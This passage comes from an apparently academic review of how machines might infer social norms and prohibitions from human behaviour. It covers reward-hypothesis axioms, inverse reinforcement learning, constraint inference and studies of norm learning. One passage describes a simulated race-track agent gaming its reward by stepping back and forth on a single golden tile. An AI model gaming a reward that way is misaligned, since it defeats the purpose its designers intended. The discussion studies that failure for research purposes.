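- **Several objectives.** A single Markov reward can represent a combination of objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum. It cannot represent a strict priority of one objective over another, or the aim of doing as well as possible by whichever objective fares worst, except in degenerate cases. A parent who wants to treat two children equally, for example, gives the next treat to the child who has had fewer, and a Markov reward cannot tell which child that is unless the state keeps count.
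- **Risk.** Some agents prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a curve to the total, so that further gains count for less. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces such a curve across all possible trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what the agent has already gained.
- **Possibility.** Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward with the same effect, but no ordinary reward works in every environment unless the instruction makes no real reference to what is possible.

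Rules about fire exits belong to the last class. A café that blocks its exit breaks the rule even if there is never a fire. A penalty for putting boxes in front of a particular door would enforce the rule in that café but not in a building with a different layout. The missing information is about the building, and no record of past events would supply it.

### Which axiom a norm would break

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a lottery gives each history some probability. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step,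 represents the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
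- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with u for the value of a history, the last axiom requires

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Promises break the axiom. Suppose Carla gives her ticket to Ann in history A and to Bob in history B. If she has promised it to Ann, A must be better, and since γ(t) cannot be negative, u(A) must be greater than u(B). If she has promised it to Bob, u(B) must be greater than u(A). No assignment of values meets both requirements. Consent breaks the axiom in the same way, because a signal can reverse which of two later actions is better.

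A goal that satisfies the other four axioms can still be represented by a reward that depends on history. In Bowling and colleagues' formula, the reward for a step is the value of the history with that step minus the value of the history without it. Promises, debts and consent therefore pose no problem for rewards as such. If Carla's state includes the promise, "giving Ann the ticket promised to her" and "giving Ann the ticket promised to Bob" are different histories and can have different values. The parent's count of treats and the gambler's running total likewise add the relevant history to the state.

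Fairness sometimes seems to break independence. Suppose a parent has one ticket and doesn't mind which of two children gets it, but thinks a coin toss is fairer than choosing. Independence requires the toss to be as good as giving the ticket to either child. The conflict disappears if the history includes the toss, because winning a toss is then a different outcome from being chosen by the parent. A limit on the expected number of violations, as in a constrained MDP, can break both independence and continuity, and including more history does not fix this.

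An absolute prohibition also breaks continuity. Let A be getting a coffee, B going without, and C killing someone. Continuity requires some chance of killing, however small, at which a gamble between coffee and killing is as good as going without. If a person accepts no such chance, no real-valued reward can represent their preference. Giving the reward a perfect memory doesn't help, because the preference already concerns complete histories. But few people could live by a prohibition this strict, just as the delivery robot could never leave its depot. A norm that tolerates slight risks may satisfy the axiom.

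Completeness fails if some moral considerations cannot be compared. A judge may think that neither justice nor mercy is better in a case, but that they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, slightly improving one option would make it the better choice, and she may find that it does not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals that rule out such incomparability. The judge still has to pass sentence, so an observer who infers a reward from her conduct will wrongly record that she preferred one option or considered them equal.

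## What restraint leaves out of the record

A reward function that depends on past events can represent promises and debts, but a learner still has to infer it from what people do. People who respect a prohibition often do nothing that an observer could record.

Suppose a thousand customers pass through the café and none of them pushes in. If the true rate of pushing in were 0.3 percent or more, the chance of this happening would be below 5 percent. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.3 percent, which in the noisy model means a penalty of at least 7.6 for pushing in. The record sets no upper limit on the penalty, and an infinite one fits it best.

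These figures measure how rare the action is and leave open why nobody does it. There are four possible explanations:

| Why nobody does it | Example in the café | What would change people's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden | Pushing in | The community drops the norm, or the gain becomes too tempting |
| It is unattractive | Ordering coffee with salt | Tastes or prices change |
| It is unavailable | Leaving by the side door, which is locked | Somebody unlocks the door |
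| Nobody has thought of it | Selling one's place in the line | Somebody suggests it |

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) hardly distinguishes between avoiding an act because it is wrong and avoiding it because it is unattractive. The designer lists the available actions, and the learner assumes that the demonstrator compares them all. It therefore infers a low value for any listed action that never appears, whether that is pushing into a queue or ordering salted coffee. When people give up a clear gain by refraining, an observer can rule out that the act was merely unattractive, but obeying many prohibitions involves no such sacrifice. Most people, for example, have no wish to stab anyone.

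Arnold and colleagues use stabbing to show why trial and error cannot teach every norm. A machine that learned this way would have to stab somebody to find out that it must not, and norms spare people such experiments. A machine that watches others avoids the experiment but cannot control which situations it sees. The record contains the least evidence about the most serious norms. An observer who spends a month in a café will probably see a few people jump the queue and hear the complaints, but could spend a lifetime there without seeing a stabbing.

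### Acts that people treat as impossible

People may also fail to think of an act because it is forbidden. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested whether people regard immoral acts as possible. Participants from an online labor market read about people with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. The solutions were ordinary, immoral (such as a mugging), irrational, or physically impossible (such as turning a hat into a candy bar). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long before answering.

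Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that participants who had time to reflect called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those in a hurry called as many as half impossible. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives a figure of almost 40 percent for hurried judgments of immoral and irrational acts combined. Time pressure made no real difference to judgments of ordinary acts, so the participants weren't just answering "impossible" whenever they felt rushed. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before data collection.

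In a further study, Phillips and Cushman asked what someone "could", "might" or "may" do. For all these questions, hurried answers were closer than unhurried ones to people's judgments of what the person ought to do. They also studied judgments about whether someone was forced to act, which depend on what else the person could have done. Imperfect Cognitions (2017) reports that these judgments followed people's quick sense of what is possible, even though people could also judge possibility more reflectively.

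The experiments do not show that people fail to notice immoral options. Even in a hurry, participants said that about half of the immoral acts were possible. "You can't do that" can also mean "you mustn't", and some participants may have meant that. A similar doubt applies to studies in which children aged three to five say that stealing would take magic. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* notes that children often deny that improbable events can happen, yet six- to eight-year-olds picture such events easily, while they have trouble picturing truly impossible ones.

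Other work supports the more modest claim that forbidden acts often don't come to mind. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research on which actions people consider by default and found that they are both likely and generally valuable. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes vegans to whom it does not occur to eat or buy animal products. They would refuse a steak if someone offered them one, but on an ordinary shopping trip they don't think of buying one. They avoid animal products both because they reject eating them and because the option doesn't occur to them.

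The noisy model assumes that the demonstrator compares every available action, but an honest customer who never considers theft has not weighed the trinket against the risk of getting caught. Her conduct is therefore no evidence of how large a gain would tempt her. If somebody points out that the exit is unguarded, she has to decide for the first time whether to steal.

The confusion also runs in the other direction, as people too seem to treat an action as forbidden because nobody does it. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* used the same method with 240 actions in 12 scenarios. In one, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and discovers just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead, lie about the nuts, or happen to find a nut-free cake in the house. Participants who answered quickly were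 more likely to judge improbable and irrational actions impermissible, even though finding a nut-free cake is not wrong.

### A supermarket with 278 obligations

A learner needs a default for actions that nobody has demonstrated. Allowing them all would let it take a trinket without paying, while forbidding them all would keep it from ever doing anything new.

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, chose the stricter default. Their learner watches demonstrators who comply with the norms and applies these rules in each state:

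- If it has seen only one action there, that action is obligatory.
- If it has seen several, each of them is permitted.
- Any action it has not seen there is forbidden, unless an instruction or other evidence indicates otherwise.

They tested the learner in a simulated supermarket, where the task was to reach the shopping baskets from any starting point. Of the floor's 437 positions, 88 were inaccessible or next to the baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner inferred an obligation in 278 of the other 349, or 80 percent. In the remaining 71, either several actions were permitted or the demonstrator had never been there. With so few choices left, a reinforcement learner reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training. An unrestricted learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

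Almost none of these 278 obligations can be a norm. An action is obligatory only if every alternative breaks a norm, and the simulation has 12 norms, such as not shoplifting, not blocking the exit and not running into people, walls or shelves. A shopper on her way to the baskets can nearly always pause or step back without breaking any of them. The learner had recorded the steps of an efficient route as obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparent obligation may simply be the best action, and that an action nobody takes may be inefficient rather than wrong.

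The demonstrations also came from a single trained agent. If that agent had varied its route more while behaving equally well, the learner would have inferred fewer obligations.

The agent had learned to behave well from a reward function that gave it 1,000 for reaching the baskets and deducted 1 for each step and 50 for every violation the simulation's monitors detected. So somebody had already written down the norms and turned them into penalties. The experiment usefully shows that a learner can pick up compliance from a well-trained demonstrator, but it does not test whether the learner can discover norms that nobody has specified. For comparison, Scheutz and Little ran maximum entropy IRL, which took about 50 hours and recovered roughly the reward of 1,000 and the deduction of 1 per step. They judged the result worthless for learning norms. A learner that sees hardly any violations can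 explain the route without a penalty for them.

The strict default also depends on perfect demonstrators. In the café, where 5 customers in 100 push in, this learner would classify pushing in as permitted as soon as it saw one customer do it, and no later observation could reverse that.

A second algorithm looks for more general norms. It compared two shopping trips with different lists, found the places both shoppers visited, and noted what changed from one shared place to the next. It inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put goods in it, pay and leave. The obligation to pay comes closest to a real norm, but the norm in the simulation forbids leaving with unpaid goods. A customer who looks around and leaves without buying anything obeys that norm but fails three of the four inferred obligations.

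The strict default makes sense for a narrow task where a violation would be disastrous and demonstrations cover every situation. The learner can even outperform its teachers by combining the best parts of their routes. But the default is safe only if actions always have the expected result. If another shopper bumped the robot into an unfamiliar position, every action there would count as forbidden. Scheutz and Little suggest that the robot could then consult a database of common-sense knowledge or a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

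### How people fill the gap

People also face cases that no rule covers. Philosophers call a default for such cases a closure principle. The principle of natural liberty permits anything not explicitly forbidden, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids anything not explicitly permitted.

*Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) found that people use both, depending on the kind of rules they have learned. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults and added a group of 40 who learned obligations. Participants read about a farm where an older mouse teaches the others the only two rules in the rule book, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. They then rated a visit to the green barn on scales from 1 to 6.

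| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

People who were told that mice could enter two of the barns thought the third was forbidden, and people who were told that two were forbidden thought the third was allowed. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, had found the same pattern in earlier learning experiments. The proposed explanation is that people assume their teacher is knowledgeable and chooses the most informative rules. The quickest way to teach where mice may go is to list the exceptions, so a teacher would name the forbidden barns if mice could go almost anywhere and the allowed ones if they could go almost nowhere.

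A demonstration by a well-behaved person resembles a permission, because it shows something that people may do. This would make the strict default of Scheutz and Little reasonable if the demonstrator were a teacher who deliberately showed every permitted action. But a customer buying coffee isn't trying to teach anyone what is allowed. She does what suits her, and she isn't communicating anything by not doing something else. People in the experiment also didn't infer extra obligations as the supermarket learner did. They rated a visit to the green barn as not obligatory, whatever rules they had read.

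People also adjust their default to the stakes. In *Unspoken Rules*, participants who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to think that other actions were allowed, but less so if an action might cause harm. A designer could copy this policy and let a robot try unfamiliar actions unless they look dangerous, but the robot would need information beforehand about what is dangerous.

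*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports experiments with 120 children aged four to six. Until the age of five, children who had learned only prohibitions were also restrictive about new actions, whereas adults inferred that those actions were allowed.

People can learn from very few examples how far a rule extends. Stegall and colleagues describe work by Partington and colleagues (2023), in which adults judged from a handful of violations whether a norm applied broadly or narrowly. Children could do so from statistical evidence by the age of seven. These learners had an advantage over an observer of honest customers, because someone had shown them examples of the forbidden act labeled as violations.

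### Rebukes and corrections

Reactions to an act can supply the missing label of forbidden or allowed. Suppose bystanders object to half of all violations and to one innocent act in 100. One objection then makes the odds that the act was a violation 50 times higher. If people do something ten times and nobody objects, the odds that it is forbidden fall by a factor of more than 900. By comparison, seeing a thousand customers never do it barely changes the odds that it is forbidden rather than unattractive.

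Several programs learn norms from sanctions in this way. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu et al., 2010) describes a simulated restaurant in which an agent discovers that customers have to tip. Because a missing tip provokes the sanction, the agent has to compare episodes that end in a sanction with episodes that do not and find what is absent. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield et al., 2015) uses probabilities to weigh candidate norms against both compliant and violating behavior.

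Both approaches add the kind of evidence Hart thought essential to a rule, but only after somebody breaks the norm. They work for tipping and queueing, which people neglect fairly often, but work badly for norms that everyone obeys. Nobody should want more violations of serious norms just to get better data.

A robot can also learn from its own mistakes. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) asked a robot to clear a table. When it tried to throw away a red object, a man stopped it by saying the object was his. The robot took the reprimand as a claim of ownership, a ban on throwing away that object, and an instance of a general norm. It finished clearing the table without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicted were his.

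This robot treats anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It represents a norm as a condition under which an action is forbidden, such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone", and adjusts the conditions as it gets more examples. In a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three norms, assuming that every action was allowed gave the right answer 58 percent of the time. With full knowledge of who owned what, the program was 99.5 percent accurate when told what it could do with every block, and 79 percent accurate when told about a quarter of them. The rules it inferred from a quarter of the blocks often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones.

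Tan and colleagues then let the program work on the blocks and corrected its errors. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes when told to throw everything away, compared with 15 for a program that treated everything as allowed. These mistakes were harmless with colored blocks, but the method requires the robot to attempt forbidden acts, which norms are supposed to make unnecessary. The program also treated its prediction as right whenever nobody corrected it. That was safe in the experiment, where a correction followed every mistake. In a kitchen, silence might mean that the action was fine or that nobody was looking, so the problem of interpreting what someone didn't do would apply to the teacher as well.

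### What people leave behind and what they write down

An observer can sometimes learn about restraint without having seen anyone act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that enters a room and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. People who didn't care about the vase would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that they have been walking around it. The method adapts IRL to consider all the ways people might have acted beforehand and find the reward that makes the present state of the room most likely.

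Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it one time in ten when crossing the room. After 30 crossings, it would still be intact only about 4 percent of the time. If a careful person never breaks it, finding it intact multiplies the odds that people have been careful by about 24. An intact vase in a corner that nobody passes would provide almost no evidence. The method suits irreversible damage, because the absence of damage is then evidence of restraint over a long period. It is much less useful for queueing, since an orderly line leaves no trace after people leave. We also can't tell from an intact vase whether people followed a norm or just liked the vase.

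Language is the most direct source of evidence about what is forbidden. "You must not push in" applies even if nobody has ever pushed in, and it shows that pushing in is forbidden, not just unattractive. Listeners still have to work out the rule's scope. Tan and colleagues note that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while she is using it, but almost never means everybody's stuff. Their program therefore searches its earlier examples for exceptions to a stated rule, but does not extend the rule to other owners. Arnold and colleagues point to existing methods for translating spoken instructions into temporal logic, which a planner can follow.

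Current language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people state rules, argue about them and condemn those who break them, including for crimes that few readers will ever witness. Text even has the opposite bias to conduct, because newspapers report thefts and ignore honest purchases. But people also recommend standards that they don't keep, and text mixes the norms of many communities. A model trained on text may therefore still need evidence about which rules the members of a particular community follow and demand of each other.

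### Adding norms that the demonstrations never express

If the record lacks a norm, the designer can add it to the learned reward afterwards. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this. Their program trains a neural network to reconstruct states from demonstrations, and gives a high reward to any state that the network reconstructs well. A separate check then searches for rewarded states that violate a norm. The program lowers the reward around them, so that a state s receives

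r(s) − λS(s),

limited to the range between zero and a fixed maximum. Here r is the learned reward, S is largest near the offending states and fades with distance in the network's internal representation, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Researchers tested the method on simulated four-legged robots in narrow corridors. An operator specified four norms: keep a distance from walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep away from other robots. The demonstrators had been on the right in 50.6 percent of corridor states, so nobody could have learned to keep right by watching them.

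A learned reward can miss restraint even when the demonstrators practiced it, as the norm about walls shows. The demonstrators' controller steered away from walls, and only 1.9 percent of the demonstrated states were too close to one. Yet 18.9 percent of the states favored under the learned reward were too close. The corrections reduced that share to 6 percent.

After training with the corrected rewards, robots kept to the right 98 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, and collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. Strong corrections made the task harder to learn. At one setting that produced 96 percent compliance with the keep-right rule, no training run reached a 50 percent success rate. Checking the distance rule at every step reduced collisions further, to 0.21 per robot, but the robots got less done.

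Malomgré and Simoens also tried norms that conflicted with the demonstrations. A simulated ant had to move forward within limits on its speed, tilt and hip movement, although about 78 percent of the states in its training data broke at least one limit. Corrections to the learned reward lowered the violation rate only from 88.4 to 80.2 percent. Penalties applied at every step brought it below 2 percent, but under the stricter version the ant barely moved. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the figures are provisional. The corrections had little effect because they could lower the learned reward only to zero, and the ant earned another 10 points for each checkpoint it passed, even while breaking the limits.

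## Inferring a prohibition from the gains people forgo

Restraint is visible in people's conduct when they give up something they want. Suppose people walking to a station keep going around a lawn they could cross. An observer who knows they want to arrive quickly has reason to suspect that walking on the grass is forbidden. Constraint inference algorithms use the same reasoning. The learner receives a reward function and a record of conduct, and looks for states or actions that the demonstrators seem to treat as forbidden, given how much they could have gained there.

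### Why a prohibition can make conduct more likely

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived their method from the noisy model of Ziebart and colleagues, in which a path with total reward R has probability exp(R)/Z. Scobee and Sastry take the rewards as known. The unknown is C, the set of forbidden states and actions. Any path that breaks C has probability zero, and Z(C), the sum of exp(R), runs only over the paths that remain. If N people act independently and all comply with C, the likelihood of their paths is

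exp(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)ᴺ.

The numerator is the same for every C that these people comply with, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by making the sum Z(C) smaller, which means forbidding paths that nobody took. Forbidding a path with a high reward raises the likelihood a lot because it removes a large term from the sum, while forbidding a path that hardly anyone would choose makes almost no difference. The best C rules out as much probability as possible under the original model without forbidding any path that somebody took.

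Suppose crossing the lawn has a reward of −2 and taking the road around it has a reward of −4. If both routes are allowed, a walker crosses the lawn with probability exp(−2)/(exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or 0.88, and takes the road with probability 0.12. If one route is forbidden, she always takes the other.

| What three walkers do | Probability if both routes are allowed | Probability if the other route is forbidden | Odds in favor of a ban |
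|---|---|---|---|
| All take the road | 0.0017 | 1 | 590 to 1 |
| All cross the lawn | 0.68 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The walkers on the road each gave up 2 units of reward, and three such choices in a row would be very surprising without a ban on walking on the lawn. The walkers on the lawn gave up nothing and would do almost the same thing whether or not the road was closed to them, so their conduct provides little evidence of whether it was.

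With enough people, even a ban that people lose nothing by obeying may be detectable. If a hundred walkers all cross the lawn, the odds favor a ban on the road by about 325,000 to 1, because without a ban the model predicts that about 12 of them would take the road by mistake. But this evidence disappears as the forbidden act becomes less attractive. If the road had a reward of −10, a thousand walkers all crossing the lawn would shift the odds toward a ban by only 1.4 to 1. Most people find stabbing similarly unattractive, so the fact that they don't stab anyone is little evidence of a ban.

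### Adding one prohibition at a time

If C can be any set at all, the likelihood is highest when the learner forbids everything that nobody did. This is the strict default that Scheutz and Little used in their supermarket. To avoid it, a designer can supply a list of plausible prohibitions, or make the learner pay for each prohibition it adds. Scobee and Sastry chose a greedy algorithm, which takes the best single step each time:

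1. Under the current model, compute the share of paths that would enter each state, use each action or produce each feature at least once.
2. Discard every candidate that some demonstrator violated.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share, and update the model.
4. Stop when the next prohibition would improve the fit by no more than a fixed threshold.

The method measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the paths the model predicts and the paths in the record. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did, but that the model expects in a share p of paths, improves the fit by −log(1 − p). The threshold of 0.1 therefore means forbidding anything that the model expects in more than 9.5 percent of paths and that no demonstrator did.

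Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but it can produce false prohibitions when there are few. In the lawn example, the model predicts that 12 percent of walkers will take the road, so the algorithm would classify the road as forbidden after one demonstration of someone crossing the grass. In their simulations, false prohibitions were more common with fewer demonstrations and lower thresholds.

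One simulation used a grid of 81 cells, with a start in the bottom-left corner and a goal in the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified several prohibitions, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the goal would almost never have reason to make.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings, shared by other researchers, of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and inferred the walkers' reward from earlier recordings without the obstacle. The algorithm then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered, but these made the others unlikely places to walk. It also marked three free cells.

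The experiment shows that the method works on real human movement when the observer has a good estimate of the reward. But the obstacle was a physical object, and the method does not distinguish what people may not do from what they cannot do. Scobee and Sastry's own example includes both kinds of constraint, a speed limit that keeps a car below 100 kilometers an hour and an engine that limits how fast the car can accelerate. A forgone gain rules out only one of the four explanations for why nobody does something, which is that the act is unattractive.

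Like Scheutz and Little's learner, this algorithm needs demonstrators who never break the norm. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) relaxes this requirement. Its method takes the reward as given and looks for a limit that demonstrators respect on average, as in a constrained MDP. One of its tests used real highway driving. In the café, where 5 customers in 100 push in, such a learner could infer a norm that customers push in no more than one time in 20. But that norm would tolerate some queue-jumping, and the customers may think that all five offenders did wrong.

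### When the observer has the reward wrong

The odds of 590 to 1 depend on the assumption that walkers dislike the longer route. Suppose the road has a fine view that adds 4 to its reward for everyone. The road is then worth 0 and the lawn −2, and walkers take the road 88 percent of the time even without a ban. Seeing three people take the road now favors a ban on crossing the lawn by only 1.5 to 1. An observer unaware of the view would still calculate 590 to 1.

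Watching more people does not help much. If the observer initially thinks a ban and a shared love of the view are equally likely, seeing ten people on the road makes the ban 3.6 times as likely as the love of the view. If the view is worth 8, the ban is barely more likely. A high enough reward elsewhere can explain almost any avoidance, just as a large enough penalty can explain any refusal.

According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), constraint inference methods generally assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. Once the reward is fixed, the learner looks for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the conduct.

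For norms, it is often unclear where a known reward would come from. Scobee and Sastry had recordings of people walking through the same space without the obstacle, but few norms have a start date that would let an observer record how people behaved beforehand. The observer could compare places with and without the norm, but would first have to know which places have it. A designer can instead guess the reward, for example by assuming that drivers want to save time, but a guess that works well for traffic may work much less well for conduct at a funeral.

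### Norms apply to everyone, while tastes vary

An observer can do better if people's tastes differ. Suppose each walker independently has an even chance of enjoying the view enough to add 4. Without a ban, half of them take the road. If three walkers all take the road, the evidence favors a ban on the lawn by 8 to 1. If ten do, it favors a ban by 1,024 to 1, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of people who like the view. Observing more people does not help rule out a taste that everybody shares, such as a liking for shade in summer.

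Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people explain conduct by individual desires and by norms that apply to everyone in the same setting. For example, someone who sees a stranger pick up litter suspects an obligation to keep the street clean, since few people enjoy the task.

Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about two scenarios. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray instead of returning it. In the other, Avery is walking down a street and drops some crumpled paper instead of holding on to it. In both, a bystander can object or keep quiet. Some participants estimated how likely the norms, desires and actions were. Tan and Ong used these estimates to set up several models, then compared the models' conclusions with the judgments of other participants.

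Participants thought the norm less likely when somebody ignored it, and more likely again when the bystander objected. In the best model overall, norms influence both what people want and what they do. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.939 with these judgments across the scenarios. The evidence for this model came mainly from the littering scenario. In the tray scenario, a model in which norms only change desires did better, at 0.981, and a model with no norms tied with the overall best model at 0.944.

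The study is less informative about compliance, which is the evidence that constraint inference uses. As Tan and Ong acknowledge, it was hard to detect whether seeing somebody comply made participants more confident that the norms existed, because many were sure from the start. The finding that norms change desires also makes it harder for an observer to infer what someone gave up. If respect for the queue makes a customer lose her wish to push in, she gives up nothing by waiting, and an observer who assumes she gave up a gain has misread her reward.

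### A learner that inferred too many norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a learner that assumes agents share norms but have individual goals. Their simulated agents gather apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. The agents have their own territories and different roles, such as cleaner and farmer.

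The learner considers 68 possible norms, which combine conditions with numerical thresholds. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a cell with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 percent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

After each action it sees, the learner updates its belief in every candidate norm, based on how probable the action would be for an agent who pursued its own reward and obeyed that norm. Passing up apples within easy reach is improbable for an agent with no norms, so it counts as evidence of a prohibition. This requires knowing what the other agents value. The learner also sees everything they do and assumes they know the norms with certainty.

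In the main test, the learner observed three experienced agents who followed five norms. The table shows average recall and precision, counting only norms in which the learner's confidence reached 95 percent. Recall is the share of the five real norms that the learner found, and precision is the share of its inferred norms that were real. The last column is a rough estimate from these two averages.

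| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | False norms, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

The learner was fast compared with methods that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error, which can need millions of steps. But the longer it observed, the more false norms it inferred. It ended with about 13 norms, of which about four were real.

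Oldenburg and Tan found two main causes of the false norms. Some false norms described situations that never came up, for reasons unrelated to the norm. For instance, the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, but the cleaner had always cleaned it before then, so the agents complied by accident. The other cause was that candidate rules overlapped. A river that is more than 40 percent dirty is also more than 30 percent dirty, so rules with different thresholds often predict the same conduct. To save computation, the learner updated the probability of each rule separately, so it gave full credit to several rules when one was enough to explain the conduct.

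The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers were required to pay their cleaner in apples, but a farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, because it took the failures as evidence that no such norm existed. People would usually see that the farmer was trying to pay.

A second experiment replaced agents as they "died" with newcomers who had to learn the norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, whereas obligations disappeared with lifespans of 600. Apples were a constant temptation and everyone always obeyed the ban, so newcomers had plenty of evidence for it. Each obligation applied to only two agents and came up less often. Obligations may also have been harder to pass on because newcomers chose again every ten steps which possible norms to obey,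 and could abandon an obligation halfway through.

Three learners with no experienced agents to copy also converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. Each tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that those norms did exist. None of these experiments included sanctions, so by Malle and colleagues' definition the result is closer to a shared habit than to a norm. But it suggests a risk in having machines learn from one another's restraint, because one machine's false inference can become evidence for the others.

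### From grids to robots

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks states and actions one by one, which is impossible for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of prohibitions with a neural network that estimates whether each step is allowed. Training alternates between two stages. First, an agent learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraints. Then the program adjusts the network to label the demonstrators' steps as allowed and steps that only the agent takes as forbidden. An extra term favors labeling steps as allowed, to keep the prohibitions few.

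Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a lion on the shorter of two bridges. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the longer way. The learner's simulator has no lion, but the learner can infer from the detour that it should avoid the shorter bridge.

One test used a race track with golden tiles, each worth a reward of 3. The demonstrators drove around the track as the designers intended. An agent that maximized the reward stepped back and forth on a single tile and earned more than the demonstrators did. With the inferred constraints, the agent drove around the track too.

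This result is useful to a designer who has written a poor reward function, but it would be mistaken as an inference about norms. Nobody had forbidden the demonstrators to step back and forth. The reward function misdescribed their goal. The method treats behavior that would earn more reward as forbidden if the demonstrators don't do it, so any error in the reward function can lead it to infer a prohibition that doesn't exist.

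Inferred constraints can also carry over to other agents. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned from this robot to one with two disabled legs and to a simple point-like robot with a different task. Both performed about as well as an expert. Constraints from two rival methods also prevented violations, but they ruled out so much else that the robots earned less reward than those trained without constraints. The researchers had to retrain the network on position alone for the point-like robot, because it had nothing else in common with the four-legged one.

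The method assumes that the reward is known and that the agent can practice in a simulator. It infers only strict prohibitions, and whether a step is allowed can depend on earlier steps only if the state records them.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy to maximize a given reward while staying close to the choices demonstrators made in the situations they encountered, without inferring constraints. This can produce compliant behavior, but it doesn't yield a prohibition that someone could inspect or transfer to a different robot.

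### Ordinary IRL can often do the same job

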